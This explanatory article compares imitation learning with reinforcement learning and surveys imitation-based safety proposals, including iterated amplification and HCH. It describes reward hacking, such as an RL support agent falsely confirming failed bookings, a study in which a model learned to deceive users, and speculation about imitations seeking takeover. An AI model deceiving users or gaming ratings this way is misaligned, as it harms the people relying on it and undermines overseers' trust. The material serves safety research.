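# Iterated amplification and human imitation as routes to safe AI, compared with reinforcement learning

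## How does imitating people differ from reinforcement learning?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on a record of what somebody did, making it more likely to do the same in similar situations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions itself, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Developers of today's leading language models use both. Some AI safety researchers have proposed relying on imitation instead of reward, because they expect a machine that acts as a person would to be about as dangerous as a person. Their best-known scheme, iterated amplification, extends this idea by having the system imitate a person who works with several copies of the system.

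### What each method maximises

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats as policies both the demonstrator, whose actions supply the data, and the imitator, which learns from them. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is a whole reply or just the next token (a word or part of one).

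Write $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the human demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the imitator's probability, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Imitation learning in its plainest form, behavioural cloning, picks $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

averaged over the situations in the data. In words: look at what the person actually did, and make the model assign it as much probability as possible.

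This is the same as minimising a quantity called the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, give the short derivation:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}\left[\log \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - H(\pi_H).$$

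The last term, the entropy of the demonstrator's policy, measures how varied the person's behaviour is. Training cannot change this entropy, so raising the log-probability is equivalent to lowering the divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when the two policies match.

RL maximises something else, the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(s, a)\big].$$

This average is over the model's actions, whereas the imitation formula averages over the person's. A person affects the reinforcement learning formula only through the reward $r$, if at all. The reward can be a game score, the result of software tests, a customer's rating or another model's grade.

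### A complaint, scored both ways

Suppose a customer tells a travel company that the hotel has no record of her booking. The support agent retries the booking tool, which returns an error. The agent has four possible replies, and the customer rates the chat from 0 to 1 as soon as it closes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | How often staff send it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
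| Admit the failure, refund | 70% | 0.6 |
| Admit the failure, offer another hotel | 25% | 0.5 |
| Dispute the complaint | 4% | 0.1 |
| Say the booking is now confirmed (false) | 1% | 0.9 |

The false confirmation earns the best rating because the customer rates it before arriving at the hotel. An automated agent could follow one of three policies. The first copies the staff exactly. The second sends the refund 97% of the time and each of the other three replies 1% of the time. The third sends the false confirmation 97% of the time, with the other three replies again at 1% each.

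| Policy | Average log-probability of staff replies | KL divergence from staff | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the staff | −0.77 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Nearly always refund | −1.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Nearly always claim success | −4.56 | 3.79 | 0.89 |

Imitation ranks the policy that copies the staff first and the one that lies last, by a wide margin. RL reverses the order. Imitation also penalizes the policy that nearly always refunds, though customers like it slightly better than the staff's own mix of responses, because the objective penalizes any difference from the staff, even if the difference is an improvement.

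The false reply's success is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The company wanted customers to have hotel rooms, but it measured their ratings at the end of a chat. If it had collected the ratings after the trip, the false reply would have scored close to zero and the same RL algorithm would have learned to choose the refund. The problem therefore comes from the gap between what the company measured and what it wanted, and the gap matters more the more strongly RL optimises the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) connects this to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the paper's similar example, reported user satisfaction is a fair proxy for benefit to society until an RL agent maximises it, at which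 point the agent may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Changing the score tends to replace one gap between what it rewards and what the company wants with another. If the company rewarded low costs, the agent could quietly ignore valid claims because refunds would lower its score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* warns that support agents in general could do this.

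Something similar to the booking story happened in an experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated customers who could not see when the booking tool failed. The model learned to report success when the booking had failed, or to talk the customer out of travelling.

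An imitator has no score to game, but it copies whatever behavior is in the record. The perfect copy in the table still lies to one customer in a hundred because the staff it imitates lie at that rate.

### What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, usually called forward KL, averages over what the person does, so it heavily penalizes the model for leaving any of it out. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_H)$, averages over what the model does, so it heavily penalizes the model for doing something the person never would.

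*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes demonstrators who steer around an obstacle, some to the left and some to the right. A learner that minimises forward KL divergence is pushed to cover both behaviours, and if it cannot represent a distribution with two peaks, it blends them and steers towards the obstacle. A learner that minimises reverse KL divergence picks one side. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) draws the same contrast and suggests that picking one behaviour works better, particularly when data is scarce.

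The standard imitation objective penalizes rare inhuman actions very little, which matters for safety. Suppose an imitator copies the staff perfectly, except that one reply in a thousand is something no employee would ever send. Its forward KL is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001, while its reverse KL is infinite. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an imitator never takes such actions.

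RL is more like imitation than the two formulas suggest. Huang and colleagues show that when the reward is simply pass or fail, RL also pulls the model towards a target distribution, which is the model's own replies with the failures filtered out. Unlike the imitator's target, which is fixed and lies outside the model, this one changes whenever the model does. In the ideal case, a single RL step multiplies the probability of all equally rewarded replies by the same factor, so if a model starts out sounding human, the replies that pass stay in the same human proportions to one another. Huang and colleagues argue that over a long run, sampling noise builds up and the replies tend to become less varied.

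### Why imitation looks safe, and why it looks limited

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the most ambitious case that imitation is safe. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a human. Since training drives the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, they conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an advanced imitator must argue very carefully for each step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the milder claim that an imitator tries only to produce what safe humans would produce.

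The claim is only about extinction, so an imitator could still have ordinary human vices, including a willingness to commit fraud. The claim also applies only to an "advanced" imitator, meaning one that has learned its target well. The arithmetic on rare actions is one reason to question whether training reliably produces such a system.

Copying people is reassuring, but it also limits how well a system can perform. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Where imitators have beaten people, it says, they have typically done so by executing human moves faster and with fewer mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalise beyond the ability of the humans it copies. Imitation also restricts who can provide training data, since only someone who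 can do a task can demonstrate it, while people who can't do it can often still judge the result.

RL's objective has no such ceiling, but this doesn't prove that an RL agent will outperform its teachers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious RL agent with a human mentor. The only advantage it claims for this agent over an imitator is that the agent is likely to outperform some mentors, and it can show this formally only in a toy case.

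### Imitation under other names

In a short note, *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that most engineers build systems that imitate people, though few would describe their work that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. The exceptions he named were RL and game-playing programs, which optimise an outside objective. He thought that people who worry about controlling AI focus on these exceptions and so get a skewed picture of the field.

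Christiano admitted that imitation is not necessarily a useful way to think about such training. This is partly right, since a photograph mostly has a correct label, which human labellers sometimes get wrong, whereas the answer to an angry customer depends on what somebody would choose to write. He was making a point about risk, and expected that scaling these systems up would not make them dangerous. They might instead stop working, and developers would then replace or augment them with something else.

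The description fits language models almost exactly. In the usual first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that this is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic objective given above, with each token as an action. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that both this stage and the fine-tuning that follows rely mainly on imitation.

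### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. In pretraining, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to be helpful. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples of the behaviour they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Both stages train the model by imitation, but the demonstrators are better selected in fine-tuning.

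In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result. This works for mathematics and code because the program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the software's tests.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how closely imitation and RL are now combined in training. The developers pretrained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens of text. They then made specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning followed by RL. When a rule or test could check the answer, they used one. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained graded the replies using written rubrics. Finally, they trained a single student model to match the output of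 more than ten specialists, using reverse KL on text the student had written.

So the last step is imitation again, but the demonstrators are models already trained with RL. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that the target is human. A student that perfectly copies a reward-hacking specialist will hack rewards too.

It is hard to say how much of the finished model each method accounts for. Imitation accounts for most of the training text, but RL's share of the computation has been growing. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the researcher Andrej Karpathy called RL on verifiable rewards the new major stage of training and said it delivered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute" once meant for pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated the best split in small models and found that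 RL's share should grow with the budget, from about 20% of computation for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Frontier models are vastly larger, so those percentages are better evidence of the trend than of current practice.

### Competitiveness

If imitation is safer, developers could in principle stop before the reward stage. Whether they would depends on what researchers call competitiveness, which Hubinger (2020) divides into two kinds in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method that lacks either kind does little good however safe it is, because others will keep building systems that are easier to train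 or more capable. Hubinger compares such a method to doing nothing, which carries no direct risk but doesn't change what happens by default.

Hubinger thought in 2020 that imitation might well cost less to train than RL. RL in complicated environments has to generate its own data, learns little from each sample, and gets expensive when the environment is hard to simulate. He expected imitation of human language to compete with RL on highly cognitive work but to do worse on tasks like fine motor control. Karpathy's 2025 account suggests that RL gives better value for money, at least on problems with checkable answers. But the RL he describes started from models that had already learned most of what they knew by imitation. His account is therefore evidence that adding a reward stage to a pretrained model is good value, but only weak evidence about what either method would cost alone.

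Performance is the harder problem for imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* judged imitation unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term, though perhaps good enough to produce research assistants that could help make other methods safe. To do better, a proposal needs a demonstrator more capable than any single person, without reintroducing a score that the system can game.

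## What have people proposed to build from imitated humans?

Even if an imitator never does anything beyond a person's ability, developers could run thousands of copies of it, each working faster than a person. Most proposals for building something useful from plain imitation depend on this. Christiano's approval-directed agent is meant to surpass the human demonstrator in another way. It generates possible actions and chooses among them by predicting how one person would judge them.

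### Approval instead of demonstration

An approval-directed agent answers to a particular person, the overseer. For each action $a$ available in situation $s$, the agent predicts the rating that the overseer would give if she considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating}(s, a)\big].$$

The overseer only has to rate some actions. The agent learns from those ratings and predicts the rest.

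Staff at the travel company occasionally give false confirmations. An approval-directed agent with accurate predictions would never copy this behaviour if the overseer would, on reflection, rate the lie below a refund. The agent could also send a better reply than any employee has ever written, as long as the overseer would recognise it as better.

The agent also differs from an RL agent trained on results. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when there are stronger moves she can't follow. Christiano accepts this limit. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions can be.

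The agent's choices also depend on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and expects the overseer to know for certain whether it will. If she always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. Suppose instead that she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to a detour (invented numbers). Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now rates higher, so the agent takes the detour.

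Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly mild. An overseer who put little thought into her ratings would get a half-hearted assistant, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may actively work against its user. But the design again has the agent choose actions by score, in this case the overseer's rating. A search for the highest-rated action can find one that she likes only because she misunderstands it, while an imitator would take that action only if she might have taken it herself. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it wouldn't look for the overseer's errors.

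He left many questions open, including how to learn the ratings reliably. He said that in a high-stakes situation he wouldn't want to use a version that learns from examples. He also worried that very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities, and thought it would be safer to predict a few hours of reflection at her desk under normal conditions.

### When a machine can't copy exactly

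Simple copying looks attractive if approval can go wrong like this. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Its main advantage is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't plan to take over the world unless the user would in its place.

Christiano thinks some obvious objections have answers. The user's actions need to have the same format as the machine's, which she can achieve by operating the machine by remote control. She may be bad at steering a robot's joints, but a simpler AI could handle the basic motions for her, and the new system could then imitate the pair.

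His main objection is that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine usually can't match a person exactly, which leaves it unclear what the best imitation is. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in exactly the same way she does.

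By several natural measures, the robot imitates her best if it fails every time. Reverse KL is about 3.0 ($-\ln 0.05$) for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly, because she never stacks slowly. Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because it can't reproduce the fast stacking that makes up 95% of her behaviour. The robot can only improve the part of the forward score that comes from her failures, and always failing improves that part most. An observer would also find a robot that always fails harder to tell from the person. She wanted the robot to stack slowly and successfully, which she never demonstrated. An RL reward for finished stacks would have taught it to do that.

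So the guarantee that made the copycat attractive fails in practice, and in this example nobody would want it. Christiano concluded that developers would have to go back to maximising something. They could infer what the person was trying to achieve and maximise that, or have a rater score how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this sensible and the only response that researchers really understood, but he still thought it worth trying to fix direct imitation because maximisation has problems of its own.

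Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, listed "robust human imitation" as an open problem in their 2016 research agenda. They asked how to design and train systems that effectively imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks, but did not offer a finished design.

### Cohen's households

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, Michael Cohen asked whether advanced imitators of humans could protect the world from other AI. Six years later, he and Hutter published their case that such imitators are probably safe. In the post, he proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer that presents images, videos and audio files, to which they respond at the keyboard. The AI would imitate their keyboard actions and treat everything that appears between two actions as an observation. Cohen chose a household so that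 people could take turns, collaborate and have time off. They would be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

The learner starts with a large set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, which has to include the household's true policy, and gives each candidate a prior weight $w(\pi)$. After $T$ rounds it picks the candidate that is most probable given the record:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ w(\pi) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

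where $a_t$ is the household's action in round $t$ and $h_t$ is everything it had seen and done before that. Taking logarithms turns this into the imitation objective plus a bonus for policies that had a high weight at the start. The developers then freeze $\hat{\pi}$ and run it. Cohen cites a formal result that with enough data, such a predictor's probabilities come as close to the truth as anyone likes, even for events far in the future. He also says that the real thing would need heuristics and approximations, because nobody can compare all possible policies.

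One model could learn from many households. Each observation would carry the number of the household that received it, and the operators would put a 2 in front of the model's input to get the behaviour of household 2. The model would generalise from everyone's data without blending people into an odd average.

Cohen wanted to use the imitations to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He asked whether enough fast copies could create a singleton, a single power that effectively controls the world, or achieve global coordination and preventive policing. The jobs he listed included monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, hacking, phishing, making money and managing other imitations. He added that somebody would still have to convince every serious AI lab to give up on superhuman AI and stick to imitating people.

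Working through a keyboard removes the physical half of the blocks problem, because a computer can produce any keystroke that a person can, but the mental half remains. A model might be able to reproduce the start of a person's mathematical proof but not the insight that completes it, and so learn to produce convincing failed attempts. Cohen granted that an imitator with too little data, or with a bad approximation of ideal prediction, could fail as the robot does, but he expected a better one to learn everything it could learn. He thought the complaint that people really want the task done was just a wish for safe advanced AI by some other means.

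### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, questioned Cohen at length under the post. In reply, Cohen described a second version that keeps learning after deployment and asks the real people to take over when it is unsure what they would do. He named it HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

Dai found a problem with memory. The imitation runs much faster than the people, so they can't see most of what it has seen and done. When they are called back, they act as people who missed nearly everything since their last turn, and the model learns this behaviour. Dai told Cohen that a perfect HSIFAUH would be like a programmer with amnesia between steps, who can only reread old actions and leave notes. Cohen agreed and withdrew his suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from textbooks, but he thought they could still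 do the other jobs if the people reviewed, say, the last hundred actions. A single action could also be a large chunk of a program, so there would be fewer breaks between actions in which to forget things.

This is a serious handicap for long projects. It should affect the frozen version less, because its demonstrators remember their own sessions, but a fast copy could soon build up a longer history than any household had.

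A related problem is that the model's answers can be inconsistent. The model is uncertain about what kind of person it is imitating and what her surroundings are like. If it resolves this uncertainty afresh at each step, it might report good weather in one answer and bad weather in the next. Cohen proposed sampling a whole run of actions together, so that they all assume the same person and surroundings. He admitted that these assumptions could still change whenever the real people stepped in.

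Dai also asked what the imitations would believe about themselves. If asked about a childhood the data doesn't cover, an imitation would presumably make up memories, and it might later notice that they are inconsistent. An imitation that manages other imitations has good reason to suspect it is one too. The recorded people never faced that situation, so the data gives little basis for predicting how the imitation would react, and Dai raised the possibility that it would panic. He also asked whether some of the managing imitations might develop ambitions to take over the world.

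Cohen replied that if real people would begin to suspect they were inside a computer, an accurate imitation would too. He didn't think this would kill everyone if the demonstrators were well adjusted. For HSIFAUH, he suggested asking whether the real people, when called in, wonder if they're real or try to seize power. Dai had asked whether the model would generalise as people would, and Cohen's answer helps only to the extent that it does.

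The weakest part of the plan is the number of copies it needs. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough, since that allows one watcher for every person then alive. He thought further discussion might persuade him that 1,000 would be enough, or that ten could earn enough to pay for rapid growth. But he wasn't ready to defend any number low enough to make the plan obviously workable.

His naive estimate was that a careful team with $f$ times the computing power of the leading reckless team could run about $f$ human-level copies by the time the reckless team's AI takes over the world, so a tenfold lead would allow only ten copies. He hoped for many more, because training takes much more computation than running a finished model, and a team that stopped training could use its hardware to run copies. The copies could also make money to buy more hardware. Dai answered that the reckless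 teams could do the same, and perhaps sooner, with AI that does profitable work without having to model people.

Someone would also have to govern the seven billion imitations. Cohen thought that people could stay in charge, because whoever controls what the imitations see can watch everything they do, and can reward and punish them using almost no resources. He called this "a dictator's dream", and hoped that making them happy would also take few resources. He conceded that simulating people who might feel imprisoned would already be close to a catastrophe, but hoped that careful design of the training data could avoid it. Dai doubted that history offers any robust way to keep such a power structure stable, and feared that running one would corrupt the real people at the top. He still thought the idea might be worth including among several approaches, since he was pessimistic about all the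 others too.

In an exchange that points towards amplification, Dai proposed letting the imitations consult a separate predictor, trained on other data, to make up for their limited knowledge of the world. Cohen agreed, saying the household could have a second computer.

### Emulating human reasoning in understandable parts

The developers of Cohen's imitator would know that its keystrokes resembled the household's, but not how it produced them. The AI company Conjecture wanted systems whose reasoning people could follow. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a plan for AI that would play chess well for the same reasons that people do.

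Conjecture proposed to emulate human thought processes rather than neurons. A step in the reasoning could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its output matched what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. The company compared this to Rust, a programming language that makes programmers label sections of code that lack the usual memory protections.

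Conjecture aimed to build a system with predictable limits and abilities kept within a roughly human range. Laws and institutions assume such abilities, so they should keep working. Its proposed test was to replace the people in any scheme with emulations and see whether the scheme still behaved much the same. Conjecture planned to use the emulations to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI. It didn't claim that they would be safe unsupervised, and it warned that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm.

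Conjecture withheld most of the technical details of how to build such a system because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't judge whether human reasoning can be broken into understandable pieces. Its chess comparison suggests that building from such pieces would take more work and produce a weaker system. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, needed a lot of custom work by people, while AlphaZero, a later program that learned by RL, was simpler and far stronger. Conjecture accepted that its route would be slower.

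One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that a small company does the most good by producing parts that others can use, whereas this plan would matter only if Conjecture itself were extraordinarily successful. Another replied that the plan was better for being different from everything else, because people knew so little about alignment.

Conjecture later described *Cognitive Emulation* more modestly on its product page, as training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows before moving on to harder ones. This is easier to build than a general emulation of human reasoning, but the description gives less guidance on how to build one.

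### Wyeth's emulation of one person

Cole Wyeth's proposals aim for a much closer copy of a single person. The earlier one, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, would use help from a slightly smarter AI kept in a box. Wyeth finds it hard to see how anyone could check that the boxed AI was no smarter than expected. His *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) no longer uses the box and starts from mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software.

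Wyeth separates two claims about uploads, each with a weak and a strong form. The weak form of upload sufficiency is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. Wyeth is confident of this, barring abuses like running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. The strong form is that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, which he believes is true only for some people. The weak form of upload necessity is that it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares someone's values unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. The strong form is that building such an agent without the emulation is impossible.

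If both claims hold, imitation learning can replace the scanner, which nobody has. A program watches a person and improves its model of her until it behaves as she would. Wyeth doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this, because predicting someone can be harder than being her. A predictor needs the probabilities of all the actions she might have taken, while her brain only has to produce one action at a time.

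His remedy is to give the learner recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily signals. The more of this data the learner has, the more nearly the data determine her next action, and the less clever the learner has to be to predict it. But it could simply read off a choice that her brain has already made. To prevent this, the developers would give it older and older recordings as training goes on, which would make it compute more of her thinking itself. They would also train it from scratch rather than fine-tune a large existing model, so that if the precautions failed, the result probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person.

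Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is isolating the person from the rest of the world. If she reads the news or answers the phone, her next action depends on events that the learner can't see, and a good predictor has to model both her and those events. Training would therefore require very careful control of her surroundings, and he doesn't know how hard that is. He also has no theory of how such a learner would generalise, particularly since a person keeps learning and the emulation would have to learn as she does. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that pure imitation can capture that kind of learning at all.

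The emulations would start by doing research. Running a hundred times faster than people, they might solve alignment problems that people can't solve in time. Wyeth would start with a carefully selected group of more than ten and perhaps eventually upload everyone. If some turned out to be sociopaths, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. One commenter objected that big differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading allows bigger differences than ever. Dai worried about people doing terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies. A third expected a fast copy's values to drift from the original's. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change.

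Wyeth doubts that the emulations could keep up with RL. He guesses that the handicap is worse than a constant factor, because human brains are inefficient and aren't built to improve themselves quickly. His plan works best if the world pauses more dangerous kinds of AI. Without a pause, the emulations would have to find a way to make themselves smarter while keeping their values, which he expects to be very hard.

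## How does iterated amplification work?

Iterated amplification, which Christiano developed, trains a model to imitate a person working with assistants. Copies of the model then take over as the assistants, which makes the team better, and the model learns from the improved team. This cycle repeats. Cohen and Wyeth would instead finish training an imitator before running many copies of it.

### One round of training

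Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the model, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. Given a question $Q$, the person thinks of a sub-question $Q_1$ that would help and gets an answer $A_1$ from a copy of $X$. After $k$ sub-questions she writes her own answer, $A$. The full record is

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A).$$

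This step is called amplification. The team is slower and more expensive than the model alone, but its answers should be better because the person can compare and combine the copies' answers.

Distillation makes the result fast again. The model trains on pairs of questions and final answers, and learns to predict the team's answer directly from the question. If $X_n$ is the current model, the next one is

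$$X_{n+1} = \arg\max_{X}\ \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)}\big[\log X(A \mid Q)\big],$$

averaged over the training questions. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrator is a person with helpers.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. A model could copy planners' judgements, which may be poor, or learn from how real systems turn out, which means waiting ten years for each new piece of data. With amplification, the person asks helpers which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. The helper with the cost question can divide it further into construction costs, maintenance costs and non-financial drawbacks such as disruption. A helper further down only has to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost.

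At the top level, the person decides how much extra cost a safer design is worth. This value judgement shapes the answers the model learns to give, so the model picks it up without anyone having to write it down as a reward.

This works only if the person can divide large tasks into smaller ones and can do very small tasks herself. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example from computer security. To defend a network, the person must be able to divide the task into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how the two might interact. She must also be able to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

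### Counting the calls

Suppose each person may ask three sub-questions, and the tree has four levels of helpers below the person at the top. If every helper were a person, one answer would take

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

human calls. Iterated amplification builds up to the same answer one level at a time.

| Model | What it learns to imitate | Human calls it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | The person alone | 1 |
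| $X_2$ | The person with three copies of $X_1$ | 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 |
| $X_3$ | The person with three copies of $X_2$ | 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 |
| $X_4$ | The person with three copies of $X_3$ | 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 |
| $X_5$ | The person with three copies of $X_4$ | 1 + 3 × 40 = 121 |

After five rounds, a single call to $X_5$ replaces the whole tree. In general, one call to the model from round $n$ replaces $(3^n - 1)/2$ calls to the human, which is 29,524 after ten rounds and about 1.7 billion after twenty.

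The number of calls needed for training grows far more slowly than the tree. From the second round on, each training answer takes one human call and three model calls, however large the tree is. If each round used 10,000 questions, five rounds would take 50,000 human calls. Running the full human tree on 10,000 questions would take 1.21 million, and each new question would take another 121.

These figures assume that every model imitates its team perfectly. $X_5$ need not run through 121 steps internally. Christiano and colleagues say that the division into sub-questions is only a way of producing training data, and that the model will generally find its own way to the answer. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which is often more efficient than solving the pieces separately. The disadvantage is that $X_5$ leaves no record of how it reached its conclusion, whereas a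 real tree has written sub-answers that a person could read.

The scheme depends on one person with several copies of the model doing better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small, since the model still has something to learn if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a team can't split up and do at the same time, and they have no office politics. The paper takes the success of human organisations as evidence for the assumption, but leaves a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work. Tests with people have given mixed support for the assumption.

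### HCH, the ideal limit

Christiano describes the ideal version with a person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

In symbols, HCH is a fixed point of amplification, meaning a model that another round leaves unchanged:

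$$X = \text{Amplify}^H(X).$$

Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. In practice, developers can only approximate it.

If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no question gets answered. He has to answer easy questions himself and ask only sub-questions that are in some sense smaller than his own. With perfect imitation, $X_5$ then gives the same answer as HCH to any question that needs at most four levels of helpers, and further rounds don't change that answer.

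If the questions don't get smaller, the equation can have many solutions. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, any set of answers satisfies the equation, including a completely false one. One of Christiano's readers raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't determine a single solution in such cases, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

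HCH matters to the safety argument because every part of it is a person. Hubinger explains the hope that people, whom the developers can choose and instruct, would do all the planning and searching in such a tree. In 2016 Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. He also saw a tension between his two aims for it, because making the people in the tree more guarded makes it more likely to reflect their interests but less capable.

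### The same loop in board games

Alternating between a slow system and a fast imitator had already worked in games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied a version called expert iteration to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The slow expert was a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move, and the fast apprentice was a neural network that imitated it.

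The training loop has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and recommends moves.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the recommendations.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves.

Anthony and colleagues measured what each half of the loop adds. They first trained a network on the choices of a plain search that simulated 10,000 games per move. After learning from 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so distillation had lost almost no playing strength. They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although running the network made it about twice as slow. Doubling the plain search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

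What the network copied also affected how well it played. One version learned only the move that the search finally chose, while another learned how often the search had explored each move. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second played noticeably better. Confusing two moves does little harm when they are almost equally good, and how often the search explored each one helps show when that is the case.

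AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, uses the same kind of loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a position and produces two outputs. One output, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each move, and the other, $v$, estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training minimises

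$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $c$ is a constant. The middle term is the imitation objective, with the search as demonstrator. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the last discourages needlessly large values for the network's parameters, $\theta$.

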